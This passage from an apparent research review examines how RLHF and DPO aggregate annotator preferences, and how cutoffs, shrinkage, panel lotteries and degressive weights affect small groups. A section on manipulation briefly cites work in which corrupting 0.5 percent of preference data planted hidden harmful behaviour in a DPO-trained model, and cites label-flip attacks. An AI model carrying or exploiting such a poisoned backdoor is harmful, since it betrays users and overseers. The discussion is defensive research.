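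Suppose 55 percent of annotators rank three answers X, Y, Z, and the other 45 percent rank them Y, Z, X. X wins 55 percent of its comparisons with each of the other answers. Y wins 45 percent of its comparisons with X and all of its comparisons with Z, an average of 72.5 percent. Y therefore gets the highest reward, even though a majority prefers X. Optimisation increases this advantage. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often and *b* = 0.1, the trained model gives Y more than 99 percent of the time.

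The Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable, which can protect a minority from the majority's first choice. Critics object that it rewards bland answers. The protection is also fragile, because it depends on which answers the annotators compare. If Z, which nobody ranks first, were left out, X would win by 55 to 45 and the model would give it 88 percent of the time.

Language models often generate many versions of the same answer, and each version counts as another alternative. In this example, adding near-copies of Z would raise Y's score even if no annotator changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a variant of the reward model that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but the developer still has to define "close".

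The protection disappears if the developer uses majority labels. The reward model then ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win (the Copeland rule). X wins both of its contests 55 to 45, so it comes first.

These results assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score each answer independently, but a real reward model uses the same parameters for all answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

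Both rules also ignore how strongly people feel. A comparison looks the same whether an annotator slightly prefers one answer or finds the other intolerable. A majority with a mild preference can therefore override a minority that cares a great deal about the question.

### What happens in trained models

The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real training may not reach, so we need experiments to measure how much majorities gain in practice.

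Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, argue that a single reward model lets the majority dominate. They simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers and trained a simple reward model on their comparisons. It predicted the preferences of the group they call the majority 56.2 percent of the time, compared with 41.2 and 40.3 percent for the two they call minorities. Sorting the raters' feedback into three clusters and training a reward model for each raised overall accuracy from 46.9 to 67.9 percent and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

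However, each group had 20 raters who judged similar numbers of prompts, so there was no majority and the simulation can't show that larger groups dominate. The single reward model's accuracy of 46.9 percent was also slightly worse than guessing, which suggests that it had learned almost nothing that applied to new raters. The test set had only about 240 comparisons, so chance may explain part of the gap between groups. The results do fit the simpler point that one score cannot satisfy three groups with incompatible wishes, even when the groups are the same size.

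In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied each group's share of the training examples. They selected survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answered differently, and did the same for pairs of groups that differed in education or religion. For each pair, they built 11 training sets in which the share of examples with the first group's answer ranged from 0 to 100 percent. They used these sets to train three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

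All the models began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Some then went through DPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to a prompt and scores them relative to one another.

On reworded versions of questions in the training data, all these methods gave the larger side more weight than its share of that data. On other questions, the models also shifted toward the larger side, but by less, and the effect levelled off once that side had more than about 70 percent of the data.

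Some of this gain could have come from how Liu and colleagues counted, because they recorded only each model's most likely answer. A model that put 60 percent probability on the majority's answer counted as giving it every time. But the pattern remained when they used the full probabilities. It largely disappeared when the models learned to write out their reasoning before answering, which kept their answers close to the mixture in the training data.

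These results only partly match the formula. Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward model, yet it was among the methods that amplified majorities most, along with those that ended in DPO. Something other than the reward and its penalty must therefore contribute to the amplification.

Methods that ended in GRPO amplified majorities least, but GRPO may still favour common preferences, though less than DPO does. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) argue that GRPO favours these preferences because it treats the rewards of different kinds of user as interchangeable. Their version of GRPO compares each answer with past rewards for the same kind of user. In a test, it correctly predicted which film a person would watch next 65.8 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for standard GRPO. This small gain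 in average accuracy does not show how users with rarer tastes fared.

A majority's early advantage can be hard to undo. Liu and colleagues gave versions of one model different leanings between the two parties, then trained them again. More supervised fine-tuning, this time on balanced data, restored the balance from any starting point. DPO on the same balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and correcting an extreme leaning took a clear majority of examples from the other side. With some methods, including GRPO, no mixture of examples could restore the balance from certain starting points.

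The leanings also spread to other models. Liu and colleagues had pairs of models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three datasets, including one of school mathematics. None of the datasets asked for opinions. They then trained smaller models on the answers. When the smaller models answered the survey questions, they differed in the same direction as the models that had supplied their training data.

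## Is there a good case for leaving out very small groups?

Electoral thresholds are supposed to keep governments stable. For a trained model, stability can mean learning people's wishes with little error, behaving much the same when a few annotators join or leave the pool, or being hard for people to steer by joining the pool. Each of these aims gives an argument for ignoring very small groups.

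### How much a small group's data can tell

Suppose 10,000 comparisons come from groups A, B, C and D in proportion to their sizes, so that A supplies 5,000 and D supplies 700. The error in an estimate usually falls with the square root of the amount of data, so D's estimate is about 2.7 times as uncertain as A's (√(5,000/700)). If opinion within each group is evenly split on some question, the standard error (the typical distance between estimate and truth) is 0.7 percentage points for A and 1.9 for D.

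An error of 1.9 points is small, but developers rarely want only one number per group. If D's 700 comparisons cover 20 topics equally, D has 35 per topic, and the error on each is 8.5 points. A reward model also has to estimate how much a group values each of many features of an answer. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) uses an error bound that falls with the square root of the number of comparisons from the group and rises roughly with the square root of the number of features.

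*LLM-as-a-Demographic*, which compares the ratings of 23 language models with those of demographic groups, drops categories with too few annotators for a stable estimate. It combines no more than two attributes, such as race and age, because finer combinations would leave too few people in each. Instability is a good reason not to publish a figure for a group, but a weaker reason to keep the group's judgements out of training. A developer also cannot simply ask a model to answer as a member of the missing group, because in the same study, giving instruction-tuned models a demographic profile moved their ratings away from those of minority groups, most strongly on offensiveness.

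Whether a cutoff reduces error depends on what the developer wants to estimate. To estimate the average opinion of the whole population, the developer can pool all 10,000 comparisons, and D's are as useful as anyone else's. Leaving them out raises the standard error slightly, from 0.50 to 0.52 points, and introduces a bias. If D's support for an answer is 40 points lower than everyone else's, leaving D out shifts the average by 2.8 points, more than five times the standard error. Reducing error is therefore a good reason for a cutoff mainly when a developer estimates each group's preferences separately, as some methods for protecting minorities do.

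### A cutoff inside a rule meant to protect minorities

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a model for whichever group it currently serves worst. The method first sorts annotators into a chosen number of groups, each with its own reward model. To do this, it assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its annotators' choices, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

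The method then trains the language model. At each step, it finds the group whose reward model gives the current answers the lowest average score and adjusts the language model to raise that score. A group's size does not directly affect this process, so a group of 7 percent can determine the direction of training as easily as a group of 50 percent.

To show why such a rule might be necessary, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users and trained a single reward model on their combined choices. When the groups were the same size, the model correctly predicted the second group's choices 70.4 percent of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, that fell to 42 percent, worse than guessing. Accuracy for the larger group rose from 66.8 to 71.6 percent.

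The MaxMin-RLHF researchers also trained a small model to write film reviews. In the training data, 80 percent of the preferences favoured positive reviews and 20 percent favoured short ones. A single reward model produced positive but long-winded reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. Further tests used a larger language model, but the researchers seem to have given MaxMin-RLHF equal numbers of users from each group, so those tests don't show how well the method works with a small group.

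Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review test with smaller and smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20 percent before it served the two groups comparably well. The rule has no written cutoff, but it had an effective one in this test, and C and D would both fall below it. The minority's reward model is trained only on the minority's comparisons, so if there are too few, the method optimizes for preferences that it has estimated badly.

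It may also pick the wrong group as the worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues worked out how many comparisons are enough to avoid this. That number rises about sixteenfold each time the gap between the worst-off group and the next one halves.

The 20 percent figure comes from one task and one dataset. Sampling error depends on how many comparisons a group supplies, whatever its share of the total. If a reward model needs 700 comparisons, D has just enough in a dataset of 10,000, and a group of 0.7 percent has enough in a dataset of 100,000. The statistical argument therefore supports a minimum number of comparisons rather than a minimum share. A developer can also meet that minimum by collecting more data from the small group, as the designers of DIVE did when they recruited similar numbers of people from every demographic combination.

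### Learning from what groups have in common

Mukherjee and colleagues propose sharing data across groups, since collecting more costs money. Groups with different priorities may still care about some of the same things, such as brevity or correctness. Their method, SharedRep-RLHF, uses everyone's comparisons to learn a short list of traits, then learns how much weight each group gives to each trait. The list had two traits in their film-review test and 16 in a test on school mathematics, so a small group has to supply much less information than it would for a complete reward model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a similar method for individuals. Once the shared traits are fixed, adding a new annotator takes very few comparisons.

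The error bound for SharedRep-RLHF uses the total number of comparisons instead of the group's own number. For D, this would make the bound about 3.8 times smaller, since √(10,000/700) is about 3.8. That is probably too optimistic, because the weights for D still depend on D's own comparisons. As stated, the bound would apply even to a group with no comparisons, whose weights would be arbitrary.

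Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on simulated groups, using formulas in place of human judges. In the film-review test, the majority's formula rewarded short reviews. The minority's formula gave 70 percent of its weight to positive sentiment and 30 percent to brevity. In the mathematics test, both formulas gave correctness a weight of 20 percent. The majority's formula gave the rest to brevity, and the minority's gave it to detailed, step-by-step explanation. The table shows the average score that the minority's formula gave to the trained models' answers. Models trained on the groups' true preferences scored 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

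| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On film reviews, sharing helped at every size. A minority that supplied 1 percent of the data did better with sharing than a minority that supplied 20 percent did under MaxMin-RLHF. The majority also gained, with its score rising from 0.445 to 0.693 when the minority supplied 1 percent.

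On mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF was much better for minorities of up to 10 percent, but MaxMin-RLHF was better at 15 and 20 percent. This is roughly as expected, since a group with enough data gains less from other groups' data and may lose something when a method describes its preferences with shared traits. But the scores do not closely follow the amount of data. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority did better with 1 percent of the data than with 5 percent, and under SharedRep-RLHF it did best with 1 percent. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of this.

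The third test used everyday conversations with an assistant. The majority cared mostly about harmlessness, and the minority only about helpfulness. With a 1 percent minority, sharing raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. The majority was the worse-off group, so sharing made things worse when judged by the worst-off group's score. The percentage of answers that beat those of a model trained on the true preferences changed by only one or two points for either group.

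Sharing can therefore make a model usable for groups of 1 to 10 percent, if they have something in common with everyone else. It is less clear how far sharing would lower the 20 percent cutoff. That figure came from a version of the film-review test in which one group wanted positive reviews and the other wanted short ones, so the two groups had no stated preference in common.

### Few labels or unusual views?

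If a shortage of data were the main obstacle, models should be worse at predicting people who supplied few labels. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues tested this in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026), using 46 English-language datasets that record each annotator's ratings separately. They trained 15 algorithms to predict individual ratings, held back about 5 percent of the ratings for testing, and looked for what the badly predicted annotators had in common.

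Squared error was clearly higher for annotators who disagreed more with the others. It rose by 0.025 for each additional standard deviation of disagreement, on a scale where 1 is the square of the full rating range. For ratings from 0 to 100, that is 250 squared points. When an annotator had one standard deviation fewer labels, the error was only 0.001 higher, which could easily be chance. The result for disagreement held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

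This counts against rules that require a minimum amount of work. Such a rule excludes occasional annotators whom the algorithms may predict well, and it does not help busy annotators with unusual views.

The study is weaker evidence about small groups. Most of the algorithms learn from all annotators together, so for someone with few labels they can rely on people who answer similarly. Few people answer like an annotator with unusual views, which may be another form of the small-group problem. Careless annotators also disagree with others and are hard to predict, which could account for some of the effect. The analysis gave more weight to annotators with more ratings in the test set, so people with only a handful hardly affected it. Lowmanstone and colleagues also note that they compared existing annotators and did not remove anyone's labels to see what would change.

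### When one annotator leaves

Estimates for small groups fluctuate when the pool changes. If a panel of 100 has seven members from D and 50 from A, replacing one member from D can move D's measured support for an answer by 14 points, while replacing one from A can move A's by only 2. Either replacement moves a simple average over the panel by one point. Under a rule such as MaxMin-RLHF, however, the change in D's figure can make D the worst-off group and redirect training for everyone. A developer who uses such a rule therefore has a reason to require a minimum amount of data from each group.

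But a cutoff creates a jump of its own. In the previous section's example, where A prefers one answer and the other three groups prefer another, removing D raised the frequency of A's answer from 50 to 82 percent at a penalty weight *b* of 0.1. If a pool of 1,000 annotators has 70 from D and the cutoff is 7 percent, one member leaving D is enough to cause that jump. Without a cutoff, the same change would raise the frequency of A's answer only to 50.5 percent.

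Chance in recruitment can also push a group below the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 5 percent and the developer draws 100 annotators at random from a population in which D has 7 percent. About one draw in six will contain fewer than five members of D. If the developer recruits a new pool for each model, D will lose its influence on roughly every sixth model, even though nobody's opinion has changed. This is very unlikely to happen to groups far above the cutoff, so a very low cutoff excludes fewer groups by chance, but it also removes less of the noise it is meant to remove.

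Near ties cause sudden changes whether or not a developer leaves out small groups. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from different models. Dropping two preferences, or 0.003 percent of the data, moved a different version of GPT-4 to the top of the ranking. In both, a user had preferred a small open model's answer to one from the version that rose to first place. The two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, so the change hardly mattered to anyone choosing between them.

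When the penalty is small, however, training turns a narrow lead into near certainty, so a larger penalty improves this kind of stability more than a cutoff can. With *b* = 1, even removing D completely would raise the frequency of A's answer only from 50 to 54 percent. But a larger penalty also leaves in more of the careless answers that training should remove.

### People who join in order to steer the model

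The case for cutoffs looks strongest against organised manipulation, because a cutoff raises the number of accounts an attacker has to control. On the panel of 100, an attacker who wants to speak for A has to outnumber 50 genuine annotators, whereas eight false accounts outnumber D's seven. If each group has its own reward model, those eight accounts largely determine what the model learns about D. Under a rule for the worst-off group, they might influence the whole model. When a method finds groups from patterns of answers, a few people who coordinate their answers can also look like a new group.

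The number of bad-faith annotators needed to sway training depends on what they do. By one measure, a few careless annotators who make random errors would do little harm. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers reversed randomly chosen labels in the preference dataset HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the altered data. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved only when the share of wrong labels reached about 16 percent for a small model and 33 percent for a larger one.

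Deliberate attacks can succeed with far less data. *SAFER* (2025) cites work in which corrupting 0.5 percent of the preference data was enough to plant hidden harmful behaviour in a model trained with DPO. The theoretical results depend on what the attacker can do. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds new comparisons may need many of them, and other work in which changing a small, carefully selected set of existing labels misled training.

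Honest disagreement can make an attacker's task easier. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) examines the system that lets users of the social network X add context to posts and rate one another's notes. The researchers calculated what percentage of raters would have to coordinate to suppress 90 percent of the helpful notes. That percentage was generally lower when honest raters were polarised or let their attitude to one side affect their ratings. A pool in which A and D disagree sharply might therefore be easier to manipulate than one in which they mostly agree.

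None of these studies tested a cutoff on group size, and a cutoff would probably not stop an attacker who controls half a percent of the data. The attacker could claim to belong to A, in which case the cutoff would remove D's honest members and keep the false accounts. The attacker could also exploit the cutoff itself. If D's share is exactly at the minimum, adding one account to any other group would exclude D.

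Verifying accounts and limiting how much each person can contribute are more direct defences, because they work in groups of every size. A minimum size makes more sense for groups that an algorithm finds in the data. Even then, a small cluster may be real people with an unusual view, so a developer should find out who they are before leaving them out.

### Discounting a small group gradually

A developer does not have to choose between ignoring a group's data and trusting it completely. Shrinkage, a standard statistical method, moves an uncertain estimate part of the way toward an average. The weight on the group's own estimate is

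*t*²/(*t*² + *v*),

and the rest of the weight goes to the average. Here *t* is the typical distance between a group's true value and the average, and *v* is the square of the group's standard error. As a group supplies more data, *v* falls and the group's own estimate gets more weight.

Suppose groups typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points, and opinion within each group is fairly evenly split. For a group with *n* comparisons, *v* is then about 2,500/*n*. The table compares shrinkage with a cutoff of 25 comparisons.

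| Comparisons from the group | Weight on its own estimate, cutoff | Weight on its own estimate, shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 17% |
| 24 | 0% | 49% |
| 25 | 100% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 80% |
| 700 | 100% | 97% |

One more comparison never makes much difference under shrinkage, and D, with its 700 comparisons, loses almost nothing.

*Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) shows that replacing a group's estimate with a fixed central value reduces the expected squared error exactly when the group's true distance from that value is smaller than the estimate's standard error. With 25 comparisons, the standard error is 10 percentage points, so ignoring the group's data helps if its real opinion is within 10 points of the average and hurts if it is further away. The next table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for a group with 25 comparisons.

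| Group's true distance from the average | Own data only | Average only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 11 |
| 30 | 10 | 30 | 16 |

A cutoff thus works best for a group that agrees with everyone else and does the most damage to a group with unusual views, which is the kind of group that concerns developers who care about representation. Shrinking a group's estimate halfway toward the average still improves on using the group's own data alone if the group's true value is within about 17 points of the average. For a group much further out, shrinkage also does harm, though less than a cutoff.

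Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tried shrinkage on 1,394 individual raters from PRISM, who had scored answers from 0 to 100. Some people give high scores throughout, and some keep all their scores close together. Raj fitted a formula for each person that converts a shared reward model's output into that person's scores, then moved each formula toward the average one. The typical error on new ratings was 25.5 points with one formula for everyone, 23.7 with separate formulas and 23.3 with shrinkage.

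Shrinkage helped most when data was scarce. It did better than the common formula with five or more ratings per person, but worse with only about three. Separate formulas needed 20 ratings per person to match the common formula.

The method adjusts for how people use a scale, but for practically every rater it doesn't change which of two answers the reward model expects them to prefer. It also made predictions worse for 28 percent of raters. Raj warns that if people with few ratings come mainly from under-represented populations, shrinkage pulls their estimates toward everyone else's, and recommends a separate check on minority raters. On another dataset, where ratings were grouped by prompt, the method more than doubled the error for two of the four language models Raj built the reward model on.

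Shrinkage removes the jump but leaves some size bias, because large groups also dominate an ordinary average. A developer can reduce this bias by moving an annotator from D toward D's average first, and toward the overall average only when D has little data. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, found that the most successful methods share information among annotators or groups without treating them all as the same. But demographic traits may be a poor basis for such sharing. Raj examined six traits and found that only gender had a detectable effect on the formulas, explaining less than 2 percent of the variation.

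Wang and colleagues describe GRPO's pull toward common preferences as a kind of shrinkage, but it does not depend on how uncertain an estimate is. More data in the same proportions would probably not correct it, because the rarer preferences would be just as rare.

Even Raj used a hard minimum, leaving out people with fewer than six ratings, which removed two of 1,396. Raj also advises developers to use the common formula for anyone with fewer than five ratings. This kind of minimum applies to a person's number of ratings, regardless of the size of their group, so anyone can meet it by rating a few more answers.

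## Can places and weights be assigned without favouring large groups?

Shrinkage and shared reward models help a developer learn more from a small group's judgements after collecting them. A developer can also act earlier, when deciding who rates, how much each rating counts, and what happens to the influence of a group below a cutoff. One method comes from citizens' assemblies, where organisers choose people by lot to debate a policy on behalf of the public.

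### A lottery over panels

Volunteers for these assemblies rarely match the population, so organisers set quotas, which are lower and upper limits on the number of members from each category. Quotas make people's chances of selection unequal. Suppose D has 7 percent of the population but only 30 of the 1,000 annotators in a pool, and a panel of 100 must include exactly seven of those 30. Each annotator from D has a 23 percent chance of selection (7/30), while everyone else has a 9.6 percent chance (93/970).

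When quotas cover several traits at once, a poorly designed lottery can leave some volunteers with almost no chance. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) introduced the LEXIMIN method to prevent this. LEXIMIN considers all lotteries over panels that meet the quotas and picks the one that gives the least likely volunteer the highest chance. If several lotteries tie, it compares the second-lowest chance, and so on. One real assembly had 1,727 volunteers for 110 places. The older method gave at least one volunteer a chance of no more than 0.03 percent. Under LEXIMIN, the lowest chance was 2.6 percent, compared with 6.4 percent if everyone's chances had been equal.

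Sana and colleagues applied LEXIMIN to annotators in a method they call Democratic Preference Optimization, or DemPO. The lottery gives each annotator in the pool an inclusion probability, the chance of being on the panel. Under the hard scheme, the developer draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons. Under the soft scheme, the developer keeps every annotator and weights each one by their inclusion probability. In the example above, D's 30 annotators would have a combined weight of 30 × 7/30, or 7 out of 100.

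Sana and colleagues prove that the soft scheme's training objective equals the average of the hard scheme's objective over all the panels the lottery might draw.

The hard scheme wastes data. PRISM has 1,394 raters with usable comparisons, but the largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 members. Scarce categories set this limit. For example, if a category made up 20 percent of the population but had only 26 people in the pool, a panel of 145 would be impossible because it would need at least 27 of them. The soft scheme uses everyone, but it magnifies the mistakes of people from scarce groups. In the example with group D, each annotator from D counts 2.4 times as much as anyone else.

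### What the panel did for the trained models

To test DemPO, Sana and colleagues trained versions of Llama, Meta's open language model, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They evaluated the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked five models' answers to each question five times, producing 15,000 rankings.

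The table shows the results for the models with 8 billion parameters. A model gets four points for coming first in a ranking and none for coming last.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US-representative subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
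| No preference training | none | none | 1.49 |

Sana and colleagues combined the rankings using six methods: Borda, Copeland, Kemeny–Young, Bradley–Terry, Plackett–Luce and Mallows. All six put the models in the same order, and the smaller models finished in that order too. Since the six methods summarise the same rankings, their agreement shows only that the choice of method didn't matter. In direct comparisons with the model trained on all raters, the hard-panel model won 61.8 percent of the time and the soft-panel model won 52 percent.

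Better representation may not have caused these gains. The two schemes have the same objective on average, so if representation were the reason, the soft panel should have done about as well as the hard one. Repeated training on the same comparisons could also explain the gains. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the hard-panel model went through each comparison about 20 times, while the model trained on all raters went through each one twice. The two models with the smallest datasets, and therefore the most repetition, came first and second.

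Sana and colleagues checked whether those two models had simply changed more during training. When they stopped training earlier, the order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly. But the hard-panel model still saw each comparison more than 12 times. A panel of 145 raters drawn at random would have been a better control. Several panels from the same lottery would also have helped, because the result of a single draw may be due to chance.

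The soft panel's small advantage might also come from equalising the raters, which could have improved the model even without demographic weights. Unweighted training on all comparisons gives more influence to raters who made more comparisons, and the soft scheme removes that extra influence. The test also can't show whether small groups in particular gained, because the principles came from the US public as a whole.

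### When no whole number fits

DemPO lets each category's number of members differ from its target by up to 10 percent. This allows 10 or 11 members from D, but a very small category can have no whole number within its limits. For example, a category with 0.5 percent of the population has a target of 0.73 places and limits of 0.65 and 0.80. If the developer applied those limits literally, no panel could qualify.

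The same problem affects some larger categories. One place is within the limits only for categories with 0.63 to 0.77 percent of the population, and two places only for those with 1.25 to 1.53 percent. The gaps between successive ranges disappear above about 3.1 percent.

Selection software needs whole-number quotas, so the developer has to round the limits, and the method matters for very small categories.

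| How the developer treats the limits | Category with 0.5 percent | Category with 0.3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| No rounding | No valid panel | No valid panel |
| Lower limit down, upper limit up | 0 or 1 place | 0 or 1 place |
| Both to the nearest whole number | Exactly 1 place | No places |

Sana and colleagues do not say how they rounded. They found valid panels, so either they rounded the limits or none of their categories fell into a gap. If they rounded the lower limit down, any category below 0.77 percent could end up with nobody on the panel. The quotas would then in effect impose a cutoff, although they are meant to guarantee representation.

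The soft scheme can inherit this cutoff, because its weights come from a lottery over whole panels. Suppose the 0.5 percent category has three people in the pool, and a panel may include at most one of them. LEXIMIN makes individual chances as equal as the quotas allow, and a lower limit of zero doesn't require it to raise the chances of these three. If no other quota affects them, each has about a 10 percent chance of selection (145/1,394), so their combined weight is about 0.3 places instead of their proportional share of 0.73. A developer who wants exact shares can skip the lottery and divide 0.5 percent of the total weight among the three.

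Sana and colleagues set no quotas for people who answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say", because quotas for sparse or ambiguous answers could have made it impossible to form a valid panel. "Other" may include people from several small groups. Moving a small category into it makes a valid panel easier to find, but then nothing guarantees people from that category a place.

Quotas on different traits can also conflict. Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, note that even deciding whether a valid panel exists is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast in every case. This is seldom an obstacle in practice. LEXIMIN took between one second and 67 minutes on the ten real assemblies that Flanigan and colleagues tested. Flanigan and Volić report that organisers used Panelot, a free website for selecting panels, to draw 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025.

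Dropouts can cause a panel that meets its quotas at the start to miss them by the end. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) reports that dropout rates differed between groups across 25 assemblies. If D has ten members on the panel of 145 and two leave, D falls below its lower limit. Some organisers recruit extra people from groups in which they expect dropouts.

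### Traits without a quota

A panel can meet every quota and still be unrepresentative in other ways. The DemPO panel matched the US population on seven traits, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, because Sana and colleagues drew from PRISM's international pool.

Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether quotas on some traits also balance a related attitude (*Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*). They treated 1,151 UK survey respondents as the population, drew 250 panels of 40 people under each set of quotas, and compared the panels with the population on concern about climate change. The table shows how many of the 40 places, on average, would have to go to people with a different level of concern for the panel to match the population.

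| Quotas | Misallocated places |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic traits | 3.8 |
| Demographic traits and party | 3.6 |
| Demographic traits, party and climate concern | 1.4 |

Demographic quotas were no better than a simple random draw, and adding political party to them barely helped, even though party and climate concern were moderately related. If D's distinctive view is about what counts as harmful, quotas for age and education may therefore do little to represent it. To represent that view, a developer would have to ask annotators about harm before choosing the panel.

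The choice of traits also affects whether people feel represented. When Kalayci and colleagues asked respondents which of two people would represent them better, sharing a party or a level of climate concern mattered more than sharing any demographic trait.

These panels used a looser tolerance than DemPO's. Kalayci and colleagues rounded each category's target by the largest-remainder method and allowed one place more or fewer. Every category's range therefore contains a whole number, but a category with a rounded target of one place can get none. On a panel of 40, this can happen to some categories with more than 2.5 percent of the population.

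### Several panels instead of one

A group too small for a place on every panel can have a place on some of them. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalaycı and Micha, 2026) gives the example of a population split into four groups, which make up a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of it. On a panel of four, the largest group gets two places and the next gets one, which leaves one place for the two small groups. With two panels, each small group can have that place once.

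The same idea helps the 0.5 percent category. Its proportional share of four panels of 145 is 2.9 places, so three places would be within the 10 percent tolerance. The developer could give it a place on three of the four panels and train on the feedback from all four. This would guarantee the category three places in total, which a separate lottery for each panel would not.

Kalaycı and Micha also study groups that are not defined in advance, using a measure of how similar people are to one another. Their methods keep the combined membership of all panels so far representative, however many panels there are. If each panel must also be representative, their guarantee weakens rapidly with each additional panel. A developer who trains one model on all the panels together needs only the combined membership to be representative.

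However, the pool limits the number of panels, because Kalaycı and Micha assume that nobody serves twice. If a pool has 30 people from D and each panel needs ten of them, D's members run out after three panels.

### Giving small groups more than their share

Developers usually set quotas and weights so that each group's influence is proportional to its size. They can also favour small groups, either with a floor, which is a guaranteed minimum, or with degressive weights, which grow more slowly than group size. Under a square-root rule, for example, a group four times as large as another gets only twice the weight.

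| Percent of total weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 50 | 27 | 16 | 7 |
| Floor of 10 percent | 48.4 | 26.1 | 15.5 | 10 |
| Square root of size | 37.4 | 27.5 | 21.1 | 14.0 |
| Equal | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The European Parliament guarantees each member state a minimum number of seats and gives larger states fewer seats per person. A decision in the Official Journal of the European Union (2023) gives each state between six and 96 seats. Germany has 96, and Malta, with about half a million people, has six. Germany has roughly 168 times Malta's population but 16 times as many seats. A strict square-root rule would give Germany 13 times as many seats as Malta.

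So far, governments have negotiated these numbers. The European Council (2023) said that Parliament should propose a permanent method by the end of 2026. The European Parliament's *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP* (2024) acknowledges that degressive seat allocation conflicts with the principle of equal votes. It suggests a square-root rule for national seats and EU-wide party lists that bring the parties' totals back into proportion.

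Developers of multilingual language models use a similar rule for training text, most of which is in a few large languages. They commonly sample each language in proportion to its share of the text raised to a power between zero and one. A power of one half is the square-root rule, and lower powers favour small languages more. With a power of 0.3, a language with D's 7 percent share would supply 18 percent of the training text. But the model then trains repeatedly on the few texts in small languages and may memorise them.

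Weighting annotator groups differs from weighting languages, because extra text in a small language mainly teaches the model that language, while extra weight for D changes the answers everyone gets whenever the groups disagree. In the earlier example, A preferred one answer and the other three groups preferred another. With proportional weights, the two sides are tied. With square-root weights, A has only 37.4 percent of the weight, and at a penalty weight *b* of 0.1 the trained model gives the other groups' answer more than 99 percent of the time.

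Square-root weights can also distort an average as much as a cutoff does. If D's support for an answer is 40 points below everyone else's, doubling D's weight from 7 to 14 percent lowers the average by 2.8 points, while leaving D out raises it by the same amount.

Degressive weights also depend on how the developer sorts people into groups. If D splits into two groups of 3.5 percent each, their combined weight rises from 14 to 18.7 percent, even though the people and their opinions are the same. With proportional weights, the combined weight would not change. The European Union largely avoids this problem because its member states rarely split, but an annotation project can define new groups at any time.

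Floors have the same weakness. With a floor of 10 percent for every group, a few people who answer alike could claim a tenth of all influence by counting as a group. To prevent this, the developer would have to set a minimum size for groups that receive the floor, which is another cutoff. Floors also use up places quickly. Mohammadi and colleagues had 117 combinations of demographic traits even after merging countries into regions. Guaranteeing each combination one place on a panel of 145 would leave only 28 places to reflect differences in size.

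A developer can get much of the benefit of degressive weights by using them to collect data but not to merge it. Suppose the developer allocates 10,000 comparisons among the groups by the square-root rule, so that D supplies about 1,400 instead of 700, and then weights each group back to its share of the population, so that D gains no extra influence over the average. If opinion is evenly split, the standard error for D falls from 1.9 to 1.3 percentage points, while the error for the whole population rises only from 0.50 to 0.52. This approach requires finding enough annotators from D.

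### Passing votes on instead of discarding them

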